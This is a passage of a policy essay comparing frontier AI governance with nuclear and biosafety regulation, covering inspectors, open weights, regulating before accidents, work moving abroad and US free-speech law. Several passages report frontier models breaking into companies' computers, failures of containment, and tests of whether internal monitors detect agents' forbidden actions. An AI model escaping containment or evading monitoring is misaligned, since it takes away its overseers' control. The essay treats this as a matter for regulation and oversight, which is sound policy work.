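A government would not need many inspectors. Ten at each of ten frontier developers would make 100, slightly fewer than two at each of the 54 or so American nuclear sites. Hiring them would be difficult, because leading AI researchers earn many times a senior civil servant's salary. Britain's AISI shows that a government body can attract capable testers, but inspectors would also need to understand a company's training methods, which few people outside the leading developers have seen.

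The agency would also have to be free to report unwelcome findings. The US government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Nuclear regulation has similar problems. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, in June 2025.

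Every outsider who learns a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses. Evaluators who work on the developer's computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, have less reason to take secrets away. A law could also require them to undergo the same background checks as employees with access to the weights.

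The speed of change is the hardest condition to meet. A nuclear inspector can learn a plant's routine and notice departures from it, but an AI company's agents may do different work every day. Nobody could oversee them by reading samples. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four break-ins, so someone who read 1,000 random transcripts from that set would have had about a 1 in 120,000 chance of seeing one.

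Inspectors would therefore need their own software to search the complete logs, and would have to check that the logs were complete. They could also attempt forbidden actions to see whether the company's monitors raised an alarm. METR has already run such tests on the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. An inspector could repeat them after every major change, much as a resident inspector watches the monthly test of a backup generator.

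## Objections to the comparison as a whole

Some critics reject the comparison with reactors and pathogens altogether. They argue that AI is too general a technology, that its dangers are still disputed, that strict rules would push the work abroad or into secrecy, and that the US Constitution protects much of that work as speech.

### A general-purpose technology in many hands

Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them. A country that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium to bomb grade or extract plutonium from used fuel. An ordinary power plant needs neither, so outsiders can tell a peaceful programme from a military one. AI has no such dividing line, because the system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Many more organisations work on AI than on nuclear weapons. Klyman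 and Piliero count 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and two from governments.

The lack of a clear line between peaceful and military uses is a serious problem for a treaty that allows the first and bans the second. It matters much less for process regulation, which applies whatever the purpose of the work. Klyman and Piliero partly accept this. They want governments to consider making companies assess advanced models in secure facilities before deployment, and they suggest that a system capable of a massive cyberattack could face standards similar to those for gain-of-function research. They object mainly to copying the controls on the spread of nuclear weapons.

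Regulators' mistakes do more harm with AI because it is so general. If they overestimate the danger of a frontier model, they delay its use in medicine, programming and every other field, whereas the same mistake about a virus slows down only a few laboratories. This is a good reason for the rules to cover as few projects as possible.

Very few AI projects are at the frontier. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He also cites a projection that by 2030 a developer could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. A project of that size would be hard to hide, because its data centre would need tens of millions of advanced chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much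 as a city of a million people uses.

Belfield says his argument would weaken if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if training became much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread a run across many small sites. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thought the first might already be happening. Leading developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs and were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Caputo expected many more companies to reach the frontier if scale mattered less. Nearly two years later, reasoning models have become important, but the computation used for frontier training has kept growing and there are still few leading developers.

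Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger problem for Belfield's reply. The best of them are some months behind the frontier. A law can cover training by developers within its jurisdiction, but an American law would not bind a company that trained a model in China and published the weights. Containment rules also cannot recover weights once they are public.

Containing a frontier model therefore gives a head start of perhaps several months before others can download something similar. How useful that time is depends on the danger. A software company can use a new model to find and fix flaws in its own code within weeks, so a six-month lead over attackers helps a lot. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine against an engineered virus could take far longer.

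Biology has a similar problem. In 2017 news emerged that a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Governments have kept containment in place at the laboratories that hold smallpox, but locking up the virus now gives less protection than it did when nobody could build a poxvirus from scratch.

### Rules that came before the accidents

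Experts disagree widely about how dangerous frontier AI is. Klyman and Piliero note that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI has not caused mass deaths. This difference would be a strong argument for waiting to regulate AI if lawmakers always waited for a disaster before regulating an activity.

The history of reactors only partly supports this objection. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but required them to get a licence first. The first full-scale American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not start producing electricity until 1957. Congress had seen what an atomic bomb could do, and in 1952 a research reactor at Chalk River in Canada had partly melted without killing anyone. But no commercial reactor had harmed the public. In 1957 a government study estimated that a severe accident could kill up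 to 3,400 people, a figure that had to be calculated because no such accident had happened.

The rules on recombinant DNA had even less evidence behind them. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join genes from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers to hold off on certain experiments.

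About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most experiments could resume with containment that matched the risk. NIH issued guidelines in June 1976, when nobody was known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for some experiments, and banned a few kinds of work, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins.

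NIH then tested this fear in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, where its scientists put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected, so the virus's genes were far less dangerous inside the bacteria than in the virus itself. Other specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not easily become a cause of epidemics. NIH eased the guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regarded the whole episode as a mistake. But the episode delayed some research by only a few years, and scientists could not have known that the tests would turn out well.

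Nuclear regulators mostly tightened their rules after accidents, but they also relaxed some. Plants used to test the whole containment building for leaks three times every ten years. Records showed that cheaper tests of individual valves and seals found nearly all the leaks, so in 1995 the NRC let plants with good results do the full test once every ten years.

Lawmakers have less evidence of danger from AI than Congress had about nuclear weapons in 1954, when the bomb's effects were well known, but more than NIH had about recombinant DNA in 1976. Frontier models have already broken into real companies' computers. Nobody has shown that a model can cause a catastrophe, and the break-ins don't settle whether one can. But they show that containment has failed at leading developers, and nobody had shown such a failure for recombinant DNA when NIH wrote its guidelines.

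A law on training and internal use could specify in advance what evidence would justify relaxing it. Trials that give some people a model and others only the internet could provide useful evidence. OpenAI ran such a trial in early 2024, asking 100 biology experts and students questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Regulators could also consider the results of repeated tests in which a stronger model tries to break out of containment designed for a weaker one.

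Developers also learn about a model's risks after releasing it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released smaller versions, watched how people used them, and published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Like failure rates, such results go out of date with each new model, whereas the Fort Detrick result remained useful because laboratories kept using the same weakened bacteria. The rules for each model could therefore start strict and become lighter as people gained experience with it. Developers would then face lighter rules on older models without having to prove that AI in general is safe.

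### Work that moves abroad or into secrecy

Another objection is that strict rules only move dangerous work elsewhere. A scientist who cannot get approval in one country may find a partner in another, perhaps with worse safeguards. The American funding pause did not cause the Wuhan coronavirus collaboration, which people often cite as an example. The NIH grant that helped pay for that research began in June 2014, four months before the pause.

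Better evidence comes from the laws that tightened control of select agents after the anthrax letters of 2001. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change. More researchers entered both fields, and American and foreign scientists co-authored more work on Ebola. But research became much less efficient, as federal funding per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. The government had also greatly increased its funding for this work, which may have kept scientists from leaving. The study therefore shows that a field can grow under strict rules when someone pays for compliance.

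The recombinant DNA guidelines did send some work abroad. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard was racing to clone the human insulin gene, which required maximum containment under the American guidelines. The team flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it had the stricter laboratory the work required. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. The guidelines had also encouraged a rival team, working with the start-up Genentech, to find a safer method. That team won the race by building the gene chemically, which did not require the same containment.

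In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than NIH and made containment rules binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Cambridge later became one of the largest biotechnology centres in the world. That is mostly because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are there, but the rules evidently did not drive the industry out.

Nuclear companies have sometimes looked abroad for faster approval. TerraPower, a reactor company that Bill Gates helped to found, agreed in 2017 to build its first reactor with a Chinese state company. It had to give up the plan after the US government tightened its controls on nuclear exports to China in 2018, and it later chose a site in Wyoming.

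Belfield proposes something similar for AI, in which countries could import the most advanced chips only if they regulated frontier training to an agreed standard. A developer would then gain little by moving to a country with weak rules. The plan depends on a few friendly countries continuing to dominate chip production, and on customs officers catching smugglers. It also would not constrain a country that makes good enough chips itself. Without such an agreement, every month that strict American rules delayed developers at home would give foreign developers more time to catch up.

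Secrecy is harder to prevent than relocation. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Iraq hid a uranium enrichment programme in the 1980s even though international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, inspectors gained broader powers to look for undeclared work.

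Governments can hide a project far more easily than a company with thousands of employees and a data centre that uses as much power as a city. Most dangerous AI work already happens inside companies, and no law drove it there. Rules that apply only on release make this worse, because a developer can avoid them by keeping its best model to itself. A law that applied equally to training and internal use would remove that incentive, although a developer could still hide individual experiments.

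### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops somebody from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority would have allowed an injunction only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

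In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that the government had met that test. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public sources. Judge Robert Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country also needs a large industry to build the bomb.

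Warren relied on what he called a "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war, while wrongly silencing the magazine was a mistake somebody could correct later. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, even outside government.

The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, newspapers printed letters that revealed the secret, the government dropped the case, and an appeals court cancelled the order. The magazine published the article that November. No higher court decided whether Warren was right.

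Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a law that would classify dangerous AI research in the same way. They expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, and doubt that the government could meet the legal test for one, because it had no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the bomb. The break-ins of 2026 give the government a somewhat better case, but they showed far less destructive power than a nuclear explosion.

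Secrecy can work without a law. Mark and Scher describe how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission before the United States had a bomb project. One of the unpublished results showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, rejected graphite and lost time trying to obtain heavy water instead. But Soviet spies later got through the much tighter security of the Manhattan Project, so secrecy may protect an idea for only a few years.

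### Code, weights and training as speech

The main cases on software come from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a new ruling. Other appeals courts agreed that source code can be speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

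In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are even further from speech than source code is. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them. People use weights to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as publishing weights as a protest against regulation. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the training algorithms that developers write are probably protected speech.

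Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues much more broadly that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer exercises protected editorial control when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails. A law requiring developers to remove certain biological data from training would be vulnerable to this argument. The right to receive information is a less persuasive objection to rules on internal use, because an unreleased model has no public audience. Rules about who can access the weights, or whether an agent's actions are logged, also have little to do with what a model expresses.

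A licence for training is an intermediate case. Mark and Scher explain that if a court decided training was protected speech, a licensing law would generally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. This would conflict with reactor licensing, where the applicant has to prove that the plant is safe. A developer that failed to show its model was contained could still win if the government could not prove the model was dangerous. This conflict would not arise if the court found that the licence regulated conduct or was neutral about content. Lawmakers could improve their chances by focusing the law on security and containment and restricting what a model may say as little as possible.

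Even the rules that look mildest are already being challenged in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that a district court refused to block the law and that xAI appealed. In a brief defending the law, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that the public needs to know how these systems work. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* say that a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws too. SB 53's requirement to publish frameworks might then be at risk, although confidential reports to a regulator would be easier to defend.

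The table shows how these cases might apply to different AI rules.

| Rule | What it restricts | Likely difficulty in US courts |
|---|---|---|
| Secure weights and log agents' actions | How a company runs its computers | Low |
| Get permission for training or internal use | An activity that may include protected choices | Moderate, and lower if the rule concerns containment |
| Get permission to release a model | Distribution of weights and access to outputs | Moderate to high |
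| Publish information about training | A company's choice to stay silent | Uncertain until the appeal in the xAI case |
| Keep research methods secret | Publication | High |

### Why gain-of-function policy relies on funding

American gain-of-function policy avoids most of these problems because it attaches conditions to grants. Scientists who dislike the terms can refuse the money, and the government has much more freedom to choose what it funds than to restrict what people do or say. NIH can also change its grant terms without Congress. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that required health charities to adopt a policy against prostitution, because it controlled what they said outside the funded programme.

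Funding conditions work best before an experiment starts. After the 2011 bird flu experiments, American advisers could only make requests to the journals. The Dutch government, however, required Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he published, and he applied for one under protest.

The Supreme Court has never recognised a constitutional right to carry out a dangerous experiment, so Congress could probably regulate both private pathogen research and AI training more directly than it does. The government relies on grant conditions in biology because existing statutes are limited and universities need federal money, so this reliance does not show that the Constitution rules out binding law.

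### What a comparison can prove

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety. Critics often say that the two technologies are too different for the analogy to help. Hatz replies that scholars use it in ways that don't require the technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, and they use the bold proposals of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy to widen the debate. They also learn from finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI because of some difference between the two.

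This last claim is right only if people know why the original policy worked. Inventory checks, for example, do not detect copied weights, so a rule for AI has to make developers monitor outgoing data instead. Pointing out that AI is software and reactors are physical does not show how a rule should change until someone explains which safeguard depends on physical presence.

A sceptic could answer that any engineer knows files can be copied and doesn't need a comparison to viruses to see it. History is more useful when it helps people notice a question they might otherwise miss. For instance, anyone studying the recombinant DNA rules has to consider how long a reassuring result stays valid, and the answer affects how a law should treat each new model. AI researchers might have thought of this question themselves, but the comparison makes it harder to overlook.

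Hatz's review cannot show how often such comparisons lead to good advice. It included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so it left out scholars who looked at the history and found nothing they could use. Most of the proposals also remain untried. Hatz also reports warnings from scholars in the field that history cannot show what would have happened under a different policy, and that some lessons rest on a single case.

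A precedent can still disprove a claim that something is impossible. The 1976 guidelines show that regulators can act before an accident, and Cambridge's growth shows that containment rules don't always drive an industry away. Neither case can show that a similar rule would work for frontier AI. Regulators would have to test that on AI itself, for example by requiring one developer to run its newest model under a proposed containment rule for three months and record what got past the containment.
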